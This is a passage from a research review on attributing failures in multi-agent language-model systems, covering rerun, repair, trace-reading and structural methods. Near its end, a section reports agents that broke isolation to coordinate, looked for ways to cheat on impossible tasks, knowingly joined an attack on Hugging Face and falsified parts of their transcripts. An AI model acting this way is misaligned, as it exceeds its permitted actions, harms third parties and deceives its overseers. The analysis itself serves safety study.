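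These tests show that the calculations work when someone has built the cause into a small model, but not how often the software finds the right step in real runs, which can be much longer and whose true causes are unknown. Like C3, the software would tend to miss an agent's habitual mistakes. An agent that makes the same mistake 95% of the time has a 36% chance of repeating it in all of 20 new attempts, and the step will then seem to have no effect. The software can also switch to a different language model from a chosen step onward, which would be a better test for habits.

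### Corrected actions and planted faults

Another approach replaces the action with a better one. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to label more than 2,000 failures from six multi-agent systems and six sets of tasks in coding, mathematics and general problem-solving. For each failed run, they gave a language model the trace, any error messages and the correct solution. Working forward from the first step, the model proposed a small correction at each step, meant not to reveal the solution, and the system ran again from that point. The first step where a correction led to success was labelled the decisive error.

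They created further examples by planting faults. They took a successful run, corrupted one randomly chosen action and ran the rest again. If the run now failed, they labelled the corrupted action as the decisive error.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained a small language model on these labels to find errors by reading traces alone. When they gave its feedback to three multi-agent systems over three rounds, performance improved by 4.8–14.2%. On one of these tests, feedback from an older method using a much larger model made performance worse. The labels therefore seem to contain useful information, but there are reasons to doubt many of them individually.

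The published procedure runs each correction only once, so luck can produce the wrong label. Suppose the real error happened at step 5, and the team succeeds 30% of the time when it reruns that step. Correcting something harmless at any of steps 1 to 4 also reruns step 5, so it will seem to save the run 30% of the time. The chance that one of these four steps is blamed for the failure before the search reaches step 5 is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). Planted faults have a similar problem. If a team fails 30% of the time from a given point anyway, a harmless change there will look like the cause of failure in 30% of cases. Repeating each run several times, with and without the change, would solve both problems.

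The procedure also does not label a failed run if no single correction makes it succeed. The dataset may therefore leave out many overdetermined failures, giving a model trained on it few examples from which to learn that a failure can have two sufficient causes.

### The smallest repair

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change that would have made a failed single-agent run succeed. For every step except the last, a language model proposes three corrections. If any of them makes the run succeed, the step counts as causally responsible, and the method keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest words. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

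| Task | Failures | Repaired | How they checked the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | Prediction |
| Programming | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | New run |
| Hard web questions | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | Prediction |
| Medical web research | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | Prediction |

Bonagiri and colleagues ran the code to test only the programming repairs. For the other 354 repairs, a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded, which is weaker evidence than an intervention. They checked 30 of these judgements by hand for each of the two web tasks. Among the cases clear enough to score, the model was right on 91% of the hard questions and 86% of the medical ones. The programming figures are inconsistent, since the paper reports 523 successes and 488 failures, a total of 1,011, on only 947 problems.

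The model that proposed corrections could see the right answer but was told not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of proposals that worked fell by 21 percentage points on the hard web questions and by 6 on the medical ones. It rose by 6 points on programming, where the model could rely on error messages from the tests. Some of the web repairs probably worked because the answer had leaked into the correction rather than because the original step was at fault.

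Recording the agent's work in separate steps also lowered its accuracy on school mathematics. The agent solved 88.1% of problems when it reasoned in plain text but 75.0% in this format, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%. On programming, a simpler method that had the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow. CausalFlow's small repairs have the advantage of showing a developer where a change was enough to fix the failure. The mistake itself may have been made earlier, since a later step can often make up for it.

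### Randomness between runs

Running the system again may not recreate the original run exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that a hosted language model may give different answers even when its randomness setting is zero, because tiny rounding errors depend on how many requests the provider handles together. A model on the developer's own computer can repeat a run exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. The conclusions can also vary between runs. Bonagiri and colleagues tried three times to repair the same 12 mathematics failures and succeeded with seven, eight and six of them.

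More runs reduce this uncertainty, but they can't answer some questions about a single run. Suppose a verifier catches half of all errors, whether the report it checks is long or short. In one run, it missed an error in a long report, and we want to know whether it would have caught the error in a short one. Perhaps it would have missed the error anyway. Or perhaps it catches errors in short reports in exactly the runs where it would miss them in long ones. Either way, it would catch half the errors in each kind of report, so more runs can't show which explanation is right. As Triantafyllou and colleagues explain, the counterfactual isn't identified without further assumptions about how chance works. For their card game, they chose a type of model that rules out one kind of implausible answer.

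Defenders of re-running can reply that developers rarely need to know what would have happened in that exact run. To decide what to repair, they only need to know how often the team would have succeeded from the same point if an agent had acted differently, say 70% of the time. This reply works well for debugging, but less well for a court that has to decide whether one agent's error caused one customer's loss.

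### Cost and environments that can't be reset

Repeated runs can take a lot of computation. For a run with 50 steps, letting the agent choose again 20 times at each step takes about as much computation as 500 full runs. Testing pairs of steps for overdetermined failures would take far more, because 50 steps form 1,225 pairs. CausalFlow's main experiments cost only about $85, or 15 cents per repair, but most of its repairs needed no new run.

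Developers can reduce the number of reruns by testing only the steps they suspect. According to Bonagiri and colleagues, a system called DoVer does this for teams in which one agent directs the others. It uses the logs to generate a hypothesis about the failure, then changes the run to test it. This approach can leave a faulty step untested if it looks harmless in the logs.

Some runs can't be repeated because an agent sent an email, deleted a file or paid a supplier, or because a website it used has since changed. Liu and Li point out that text logs are not enough to restore such a situation and that developers need environment snapshots and random seeds. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids the problem by using imitation tools that have no real effects. A developer can also replay the results that the real tools returned, but these cover only the requests the agent made, so a corrected agent that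 searches for something new will have no recorded result to use. When a team includes another company's agent, that company may refuse to let anyone run it again.

Developers can address this objection by preparing before anything fails. They can save the environment at regular intervals and test the team in a copy where mistakes do no harm. This works well for software whose whole environment is on one computer, but it doesn't help much with a failure that has already happened in the outside world.

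### Actions the agent would never take

The result also depends on which replacement the developer tries. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which two voters control blocks of votes, one much larger than the other. If the larger voter can split its block evenly between the candidates, the smaller voter could have decided the election and has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. This is true even if the smaller voter has one vote, the larger has 1,000, and the larger voter would never choose to split them. If the rules don't allow splitting, the smaller voter could not have changed the outcome and has a degree of 0.

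With AI agents, the problem is worst when the replacement action comes from a model that has access to the right answer. Such a model could make many failed runs succeed by adding a hint at the first step, even if the agent's original action there was reasonable. Letting the agent choose again avoids this, because every replacement is something the agent might have done. But an agent that habitually makes a mistake tends to repeat it when it chooses again, so the new run still fails and the method doesn't blame the agent.

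One argument for using corrected actions is that people often judge conduct by what a competent person would have done, even if the person being judged would never have done it. That seems right for deciding whether an agent did its job properly, as long as the corrected action uses only information the agent had at the time. A developer who wants to know whether a failure was bad luck should instead let the same agent choose again.

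## Finding the responsible agent by reading the record

A person or a language model can read the trace of a failed run without rerunning anything, so this method works even after the team has emailed a customer or paid a supplier. It also usually costs much less than rerunning every step. A trace contains more information than the rosters and outcomes used by the statistical models. Those models had to treat the agents' errors as hidden, but a trace may show which agent invented a fact and which agents repeated it.

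The trace doesn't show whether an error was decisive, so the reader has to predict whether the team would have succeeded without it. That prediction can be wrong even when the reader has identified the error correctly.

### How experts labelled 184 failures

To test how well language models can find the responsible agent by reading the record, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent generated 126 of these systems, one for each task, and the dataset includes one failed run from each. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. The tasks were real-world questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench.

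Three experts divided the traces among themselves. For each trace, an expert named the agent most responsible, the step where it erred and the reason, and flagged the label if unsure. The experts flagged between 15% and 30% of their labels. They discussed these until all three agreed, and then each checked another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or almost half an hour per failure. To find out whether a browsing agent had overlooked something, for example, an expert had to visit the same websites.

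In many runs, several agents made mistakes, and the experts had to choose the mistake that mattered most. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can be subjective. The labels are predictions that the experts agreed on but did not test with new runs.

### Three ways for a language model to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, look for the same errors in three ways:

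1. All at once: the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
2. Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one that it thinks contains a mistake.
3. Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then divides that half again, until one step is left.

The table shows how often each method matched the experts' labels. The figures are averages over the two kinds of team, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

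| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best scores, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, came from different methods. Reading the whole record at once lets the model compare the agents, but language models often struggle to find one detail in a long text. Reading step by step lets the model focus on one action at a time, but the model has to judge each action before seeing what followed.

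Naming the agent is also easier than finding the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in one run, so a reader can point to the wrong step and still name the right agent. The all-at-once method picked the wrong step in more than four fifths of the failures where it named the right agent. The agent's name may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which agent to replace, but it doesn't show what the agent did wrong.

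All three methods did especially badly on long traces, and almost never found the right step in traces of 93 to 130 steps. When Zhang and colleagues also accepted answers within five steps of the right one, the all-at-once method scored 43% on the hand-built team. Some of that score is luck, because an 11-step window covers about a fifth of an average trace from that team.

A combined method had the model read the whole trace to name an agent, then go through only that agent's actions step by step. On the hand-built team, this raised the score for identifying the faulty step from 7.9% to 12.3%, but it used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the trace once.

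The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. Mistakes about single runs can cancel out when errors are counted across many runs, as long as the model isn't biased toward blaming one agent. This result doesn't rule out such a bias, because a model that blamed the browsing agent for every failure would have reached the same conclusion.

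### How much newer methods have improved

A 2026 method called CHIEF has since scored higher. When the model was given the correct answer, the three original methods' best scores on the automatically generated teams were 54% for identifying the responsible agent and 26% for identifying the step, while CHIEF scored 77% and 52%. On the hand-built team, the original methods' best scores were 55% and 7%, and CHIEF scored 78% and 29%.

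Better language models explain part of the improvement. *DeFA* (2026) ran the step-by-step method with newer models on all 184 failures. The method identified the right agent in 41–47% of cases and the right step in 22–27%. With GPT-4o, the figures are 28–35% and 13–20%, depending on whether the model was given the correct answer.

Researchers have also shortened the parts of the trace that are far from the step the model is examining. ECHO, the method in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025), keeps the full text of that step and its immediate neighbours, the main reasoning from steps two or three away, and a summary of steps four to six away. It reduces everything else to milestones.

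Three analysts then study the result. They are the same language model with different instructions, such as to demand strong evidence before blaming any agent, or to look for errors that several agents share. They vote on which agent was responsible and then on which step, and more confident votes carry more weight. ECHO named the right agent in about 68% of failures and the right step in 27–29%.

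### Turning the trace into a causal graph

A trace lists steps in order of time, but an error spreads through the agents that use each other's work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, designed CHIEF to follow those connections. A language model does the work in three stages:

1. It divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent saw, thought, did and got back. It then links each step to the earlier steps whose output it used, which gives a *causal graph* of the run.
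2. It writes down what each subtask needed to achieve. Working backward from the last subtask, it looks for subtasks, agents and steps that fell short.
3. It separates causes from consequences. A step that received good information and produced a bad result gets the blame, while a step that only passed on bad information does not. Errors that the team later corrected don't count.

CHIEF's last stage has a rule for teams that get stuck in a loop. It attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps giving the same order despite repeated errors, and to the agent carrying out the orders if that agent still fails when the planner tries new approaches.

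The graph is not enough by itself. With only the first stage, the method identified the right agent in 38% of the hand-built team's failures, compared with 50% for reading the whole trace at once. With all three stages, it reached 78%. The graph also depends on the language model's reading of the trace, so if the model adds a link that isn't there, the method can identify the wrong agent.

The hand-built team has only 58 failures, so scores on them are imprecise. CHIEF found the right step in 17 of them (29%), with a 95% interval of about 19% to 42%. The method in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, which compares repeated runs of the same task, scored 41% on this measure but used about eight times as many tokens.

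### When no single correction is enough

In an overdetermined failure, no single correction would have prevented the failure, so no step passes Zhang and colleagues' test for a decisive error. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to these cases by attributing the failure to the step whose correction would reduce it most.

Their method also begins with a graph. A language model lists the apparent mistakes and links an earlier step to a later one only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The method uses the graph to choose a first suspect.

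The method then writes a corrected version of the steps and predicts how the run would have ended if only the first few had been right. It scores each prediction by how close its meaning is to the correct answer:

effect of step i = score after correcting steps 1 to i − score after correcting steps 1 to i − 1

Starting from the first suspect, it follows the graph in both directions, collects steps with positive effects and chooses one of them.

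In one run, Magentic-One had to find the character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant agent made up a solution from them at step 12. The team answered "k", but the correct answer was a backtick. DCFA predicted that correcting step 8 or step 9 would help but would not be enough, so it attributed the failure to the assistant, which matches the experts' label. Still, the assistant might have answered correctly if it had received complete definitions, and DCFA did not rerun the team to test this.

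The formula's results also depend on the order in which errors are corrected. If either of two errors was enough to ruin a run, correcting the first changes nothing, and the second gets all the blame because the run succeeds only once it is corrected too. If the failure needed both errors, correcting the first saves the run, so the first gets all the blame. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each error's effect over every order. Similarity of meaning is also a crude measure of success, since a wrong date may be rated very similar to the correct one.

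### Comparing the methods fairly

Many published comparisons mix scores from different language models. Wang, Wang and colleagues avoided this by running every method on the same six models. The table gives the average share of failures in which each method found the right step.

| Method | Automatically generated teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Binary search | 25.1% | 8.3% |
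| Step by step | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ECHO | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

DCFA clearly leads on the automatically generated teams and leads by less on the hand-built team. It is also slower, taking about 300 seconds per trace compared with 31 for ECHO. The labels come from Who&When, where experts looked for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. The scores therefore don't measure how well DCFA handles failures that no single correction would have prevented.

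ECHO leads by only three points in this test, a smaller advantage than in its own paper. There, Banerjee and colleagues reported 28% for ECHO and 7% for the step-by-step method on the hand-built team when both were given the correct answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of ECHO because no official code was available, so it may be weaker than the original. But Chen and colleagues also tried to reproduce ECHO and three other methods, and could not match the published results.

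This test did not include CHIEF. DCFA's best score on the automatically generated teams, 53%, is close to CHIEF's 52%, but the two used different language models, so it isn't clear which method is better. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported finding the right step more often than CHIEF on both kinds of team. It also found that every method was much worse at finding steps than at naming agents.

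### What a reader misses when the trace is incomplete

Who&When records the agents' outputs but not all of their inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes each agent's inputs and instructions, along with the system's design. The failures come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components.

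They tested a language model that could look up any part of the trace as needed, and then removed some of the information.

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task or system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |

When the model was given only outputs, it found the right step little more than half as often as when it was also given inputs. A developer can avoid this drop by recording inputs before anything goes wrong. Letting the model check its guesses with short reruns brought a smaller gain, from 30% to 33%.

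Early errors are hard to find even in a full trace. In Magentic-One's runs, the model found the faulty step in 52% of cases when that step was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. A bad plan can look reasonable until a later search fails, while a wrong calculation near the end may contradict the evidence.

TraceElephant also defines the step to blame differently. Chen and colleagues choose the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Taken literally, this would often select one of the last steps in the run, because a language model's output is partly random and a later agent might still reach the right answer by chance.

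In practice, the annotators also considered the agents' roles, which is why Chen and colleagues blame the verifier in the earlier example of the invented fact. That judgment depends on what the verifier's job was, so if its instructions were vague, two annotators could reasonably blame different agents.

### Whether each failure has one right answer

The experts who differed in up to about 60% of cases were labelling MP-Bench, which In and colleagues built to test whether a failure can have several valid attributions. Three experts independently reviewed 289 traces. They could mark as many steps as they liked, and they explained what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one.

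If several answers are reasonable, accuracy against a single label underrates a good reader. Suppose that for some kind of failure, 50% of experts would choose one step, 30% another and 20% a third. If the benchmark uses one expert's choice as the label, even a reader that always picks the most popular step would score only 50% on average. A second expert would match the label only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A language model that scored 38% would do as well as the second expert but would appear wrong most of the time.

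In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them and compare that ranking with one from a language model. The model reads each trace three times and ranks steps by how often it marks them. A perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built team, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the automatically generated teams, where random rankings scored 0.31.

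They conclude that language models seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks allowed only one answer. This goes further than their evidence. An expert who marks every flaw will often disagree with one who marks only serious flaws, even if both would name the same step as the worst. The new score also gives credit for partly correct rankings, so it can't be compared directly with the share of exact matches. Nobody corrected the marked steps and ran the teams again, so some of those steps may have had no effect on the result.

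People agree more when they have to choose one step. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. If any two different steps count as a complete disagreement, 0.64 means that two annotators chose the same step at least 64% of the time. The best automated method matched the final labels only 33% of the time, so ambiguity seems to explain only part of the low scores. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues also say the traces were divided evenly among the annotators, so it is unclear how many traces received more than one independent label.

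Researchers have handled this ambiguity in different ways. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has three people label every trace independently and keeps a label if at least two agree. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents per failure, each with its own faulty steps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to a failure. For example, if an agent repeats a search that has already failed, each repetition is labeled, but not the first attempt.

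A developer can work through a ranked list of suspects by starting with the steps that most readers mark and testing them with new runs. Using different language models as the readers helps. When In and colleagues combined one reading from each of three models, the score on the hand-built team rose to as much as 0.50, compared with 0.44 for three readings by the best single model. Readings by different models differed more than repeated readings by the same model, so they were more likely to identify different problems.

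Another way to avoid disputed labels is to plant faults in successful runs, as in *AgenTracer*. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failures made this way. Before testing a reader, researchers have to remove any record of where they planted the fault, as *BLADE* (2026) does. Even with planted faults, some failures have more than one acceptable attribution, according to *DeFA*.

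## The case that the system failed, not an agent

Most attribution methods attribute a failure to agents, even if it came from the way somebody put the agents together. Suppose a company's stock agent reorders a product when the warehouse runs low, and its sales agent reorders it after any large sale. When a large sale empties the warehouse, both agents place an order, and the company buys twice what it needs. Stopping either order would have prevented the problem, so the but-for test counts each agent as a cause. But both agents followed their instructions, and a more capable model with the same instructions would probably have placed the same order. The company could fix the problem by letting only one agent reorder the product.

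### Safe agents in an unsafe group

The Gradient Institute's claim that safe agents don't guarantee a safe collection of agents comes from a report on teams that a single organisation controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six ways for such a team to fail:

- One agent's unreliable work spreads to the agents that depend on it.
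- Agents misread each other, lose information or get stuck in loops.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do.
- Agents with individually sensible goals produce a poor result together.

Some of these still involve a mistake by an individual agent. If unreliable work spreads, some agent produced it. The case for blaming the system is stronger when agents are built on similar models, because similarity is a property of the group and individual scores don't reveal it, as in the earlier example of majority voting. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole system.

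Reid and colleagues explain how to look for these failures, but they don't measure how often each kind occurs in practice.

### The problem of many hands

Political philosophers face a similar problem with governments, which Thompson (1980) called the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it.

Thompson would ask whether each official helped cause the result and acted voluntarily, and then examine their excuses. He rejects blaming whoever is in charge or the government as a whole, because he thinks both approaches distort what responsibility means.

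Thompson's approach suggests that even when no agent is at fault, some of the people who built the system may be. In the standard example, somebody gave two agents the same job. If two departments each wrote one agent's instructions without knowing about the other agent, both departments have a reasonable excuse, but a manager who knew about both agents and let them run without comparing their instructions has a weaker one.

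### What goes wrong in real teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces from five systems without deciding in advance what kinds of failure to look for, and stopped when further traces revealed no new kinds. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and every expert spent over 20 hours on them.

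Three experts then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times with different traces. Their agreement in the final rounds averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then used the definitions to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77.

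| Category | Share of problems | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

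The labels describe what went wrong, not why, so the first row doesn't show that bad design caused 44% of the problems. The experts' high agreement shows that they recognised the same problems, but it doesn't establish the causes. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may ignore a task's requirements because of the system's design, an unclear request or a weak language model. The second category is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes agents acting against their own reasoning, which an agent can do when working alone.

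Their experiments with ChatDev, a simulated software company, are better evidence that structure matters. One agent sometimes ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say helped raise the success rate by 9.4%. ChatDev's reviewers had also approved a chess program that compiled but didn't work properly, because they never checked it against the rules of chess. Adding a check that programs met the task's overall aim raised the success rate by 15.6%. The language model was the same throughout, so the structure must have caused some of the failures. A better model might have avoided some of them too, and many tasks still failed after the changes.

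Cemri and colleagues also compared two language models in MetaGPT, another simulated software company. With the same design, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system-design problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this category partly measures the quality of the model. The structure also affected what went wrong. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer problems than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification. These models are old, so the shares may be different for current systems.

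Some failures can happen only in certain structures. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared MAST with the failures they found among agents that had separate owners and private files. Repeating steps, the most common failure in MAST, had no counterpart among these agents because it depends on agents sharing a process. MAST, in turn, did not include the failures they found that require separate owners or private information.

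The cause can also be a mismatch between the model and the system. AgentVerse, for example, has a language model list the agents to recruit, and the list must follow an exact format. *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse with a fairly small model and found that format errors caused 53% of its failures on one set of questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. A better model would probably make fewer format errors, and a more flexible system could accept some of the answers AgentVerse rejected. Since either change could work, blaming only the model or only the system would be arbitrary.

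### When a method leaves out the infrastructure

A method that tests only the agents' actions will attribute a failure to an agent even when the infrastructure was at fault. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles payments. A customer's payment goes through, but the message confirming it gets lost. The agent checks, sees no payment and closes the case, so the customer never receives the goods. The method will find that shipping the goods would have avoided the loss, and will attribute the failure to the agent, even though the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid.

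Sharma avoids this by running the same case again with the faults repaired and dividing the loss into three parts:

- infrastructure effect = actual loss − the same agent's loss without the faults
- agent effect = the same agent's loss without the faults − the best available agent's loss without the faults
- remainder = the best available agent's loss without the faults

Suppose an agent loses $100. Without the infrastructure faults, it would have lost $30, and the best available agent would have lost $10. The infrastructure then accounts for $70 of the loss and the agent's decisions for $20. Even the best available agent would have lost the remaining $10.

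The three parts always add up to the total, but they can be negative. One of Sharma's agents shipped goods at the first sign of payment and lost slightly less with the faults than without them. Sometimes the missing message would have led it to ship too soon.

Sharma tested several methods on 545 simulated cases with known causes. The infrastructure was at fault in 365 of them. A method that used only the agent's actions attributed the failure to the agent every time, and so assigned it $114,383.40 of losses that the infrastructure had caused. Sharma points out that this result was certain in advance, because the method could not attribute a failure to a lost message.

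Sharma recovered 82.4% of the infrastructure losses by repairing only one message in each case, the one whose repair helped most. Some losses disappeared only when Sharma repaired two messages together. Searching for the smallest set of repairs that would remove each loss recovered all the losses. This search took an average of 2.3 new runs per case, compared with 280 to calculate Shapley values for all the messages.

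These were simple programs working alone in one simulated payment system, so the figures are weak evidence of how often infrastructure causes the failures of real AI teams. But an analysis of a team's failure can also leave out a cause. If a shared database gives three agents outdated information and the team fails, a method based only on the agents' actions can only attribute the failure to one or more of them. This is another reason to record each agent's inputs, including when they arrived.

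### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the records with OpenAI's permission and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did this work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

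The investigators could trace many actions to individual agents. They identified the agent that set up the main message board and a coordinator that, while active, sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

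It is much less clear that any one of these agents was decisive. Other agents had started a different message board about five hours before the main one, so they would probably have found a way to communicate without the main board's founder. The coordinator played only a minor part in organising the attack, which other agents led. Over 90% of the 533 agents already using the board before the attack joined in. Replacing one of them with another copy of the same model would probably have made little difference.

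The conditions OpenAI created also contributed. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents shared infrastructure that let them notice each other, and some could keep working for days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

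This is still a poor example of safe agents forming an unsafe group. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined partly to help the other agents. An agent that does this is unsafe even if hundreds of others do the same. The case is difficult because so many agents were at fault, whereas in the standard example neither agent was.

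The investigators could not determine how much each of the 700 agents contributed. Their records lacked almost 10% of the activity on the message board. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were only small tests. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes.

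The investigators couldn't divide the blame between the model and the system around it. OpenAI's terms for the investigation excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. They also had no access to the internal model, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved under other conditions.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes plans for better security, closer monitoring and changes to how the company trains its models. Doing all of this makes sense after a serious incident, but if such attacks stop, outsiders won't be able to tell which change stopped them.

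### Adding structure to the model

People who favour statistical attribution can reply that a team's structure is one more cause to estimate. The additive model would become:

failure rate = baseline + agents' contributions + effect of the structure + interactions

The structure might be the order in which agents work, or whether one of them checks the result. The interactions include how agents complement each other and how an agent can do well in one structure but badly in another.

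Some evidence suggests that a team's structure has predictable effects. In case studies from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a team whose members criticised each other's answers abandoned a correct minority view. In a team that worked in sequence, the later agents answered confidently without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence. The paper concludes that it seems feasible to predict a team's likely failures from its configuration alone. A few case studies are weak evidence for this, but developers could test it on many more teams.

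The developer has to vary a structure to estimate its effect. Rotating the agents isn't enough if every team has the same structural flaw, because the flaw raises every team's failure rate and looks like part of the difficulty of the task. In the stock example, the company could try many models in both roles and find that they all order too much. It would discover the cause only by changing which agent reorders. The developer also has to use the same agents in different structures. If the best agents always work in teams with a verifier, the developer can't separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of better agents.

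This reply works well for systems that run the same kinds of task many times, but anyone who makes it has to accept part of the case for blaming the system. If two agents fail only when they work together, the model can measure how many extra failures the pair has, but the data don't determine how to divide those failures between them. The reply is also less useful for an event like the Hugging Face attack, which nobody can safely repeat hundreds of times with different structures.

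### Replacing the agent or changing the structure

A developer can test whether the blamed agent or the system's structure is the main problem by comparing repairs. If the agent is the main problem, replacing it should help more than changing the structure. A new agent in the same role should fail almost as often as the old one if the main problem is the structure.

Suppose that an attribution method blames agent C for a team's failures. The developer tries replacing C, adding a check on the final answer, and doing both, with tasks assigned at random. In this invented example, the failure rates are:

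| | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 40% | 15% |
| Replacement for C | 30% | 12% |

Replacing C lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points, while adding the check lowers it by 25. The check is therefore the better repair, even though C fails more often than its replacement. With 100 runs of each combination, the 15-point difference would be about 2.6 times its standard error.

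Without the check, replacing C prevents 10 failures in every 100 runs, but with the check it prevents only 3, because the check already catches many of C's errors. If the two repairs didn't overlap, doing both would lower the failure rate to 5% instead of 12%. The developer would need about 560 runs of each combination for this interaction of 7 percentage points to be twice its standard error.

The result depends on which repairs the developer tries. A replacement for C could beat a careless check but lose to a thorough one, and replacements also vary in quality. The comparison is fairer if the repairs take about the same effort and the developer tries more than one of each kind. The developer should also try replacing an agent that the method didn't flag. If that helps as much as replacing C, the method has not found anything special about C.

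Cemri and colleagues came close to this test, but they changed the language model behind all of MetaGPT's agents at once, and they compared MetaGPT with ChatDev, which differs from it in many ways. Their results show that models and structures both matter, but they don't show whether replacing one blamed agent would have helped more than adding a check.

Some repairs, such as adding a verifier, introduce both a new agent and a new check. To separate their effects, the developer can keep the check and try different models as the verifier. If even a weak model prevents most of the failures, the system mainly lacked a check. If only a strong model does, the benefit also depends on the verifier's ability.

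## Where the comparison with human teams breaks down

Replacing a blamed agent makes sense only if it would bring the same weakness to its next run. The statistical methods described so far mostly come from studies of workers, athletes and political parties, which keep their identity as they move from team to team. Some of these methods' assumptions fit AI agents less well than people, but AI agents are much easier to experiment on.

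### People who improve every team they join

The best evidence of lasting individual effects comes from a laboratory experiment in *Team Players* (Weidmann and Deming, 2021). Weidmann and Deming first tested people alone on three kinds of problem: memorising words and images, finding the maximum of an unknown function, and recognising patterns in shapes. They then randomly assigned each person to up to four teams of three, which worked on similar problems. Every team had one member from each third of the solo scores. The final data covered 255 people and 343 teams.

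For each team, they calculated a surplus:

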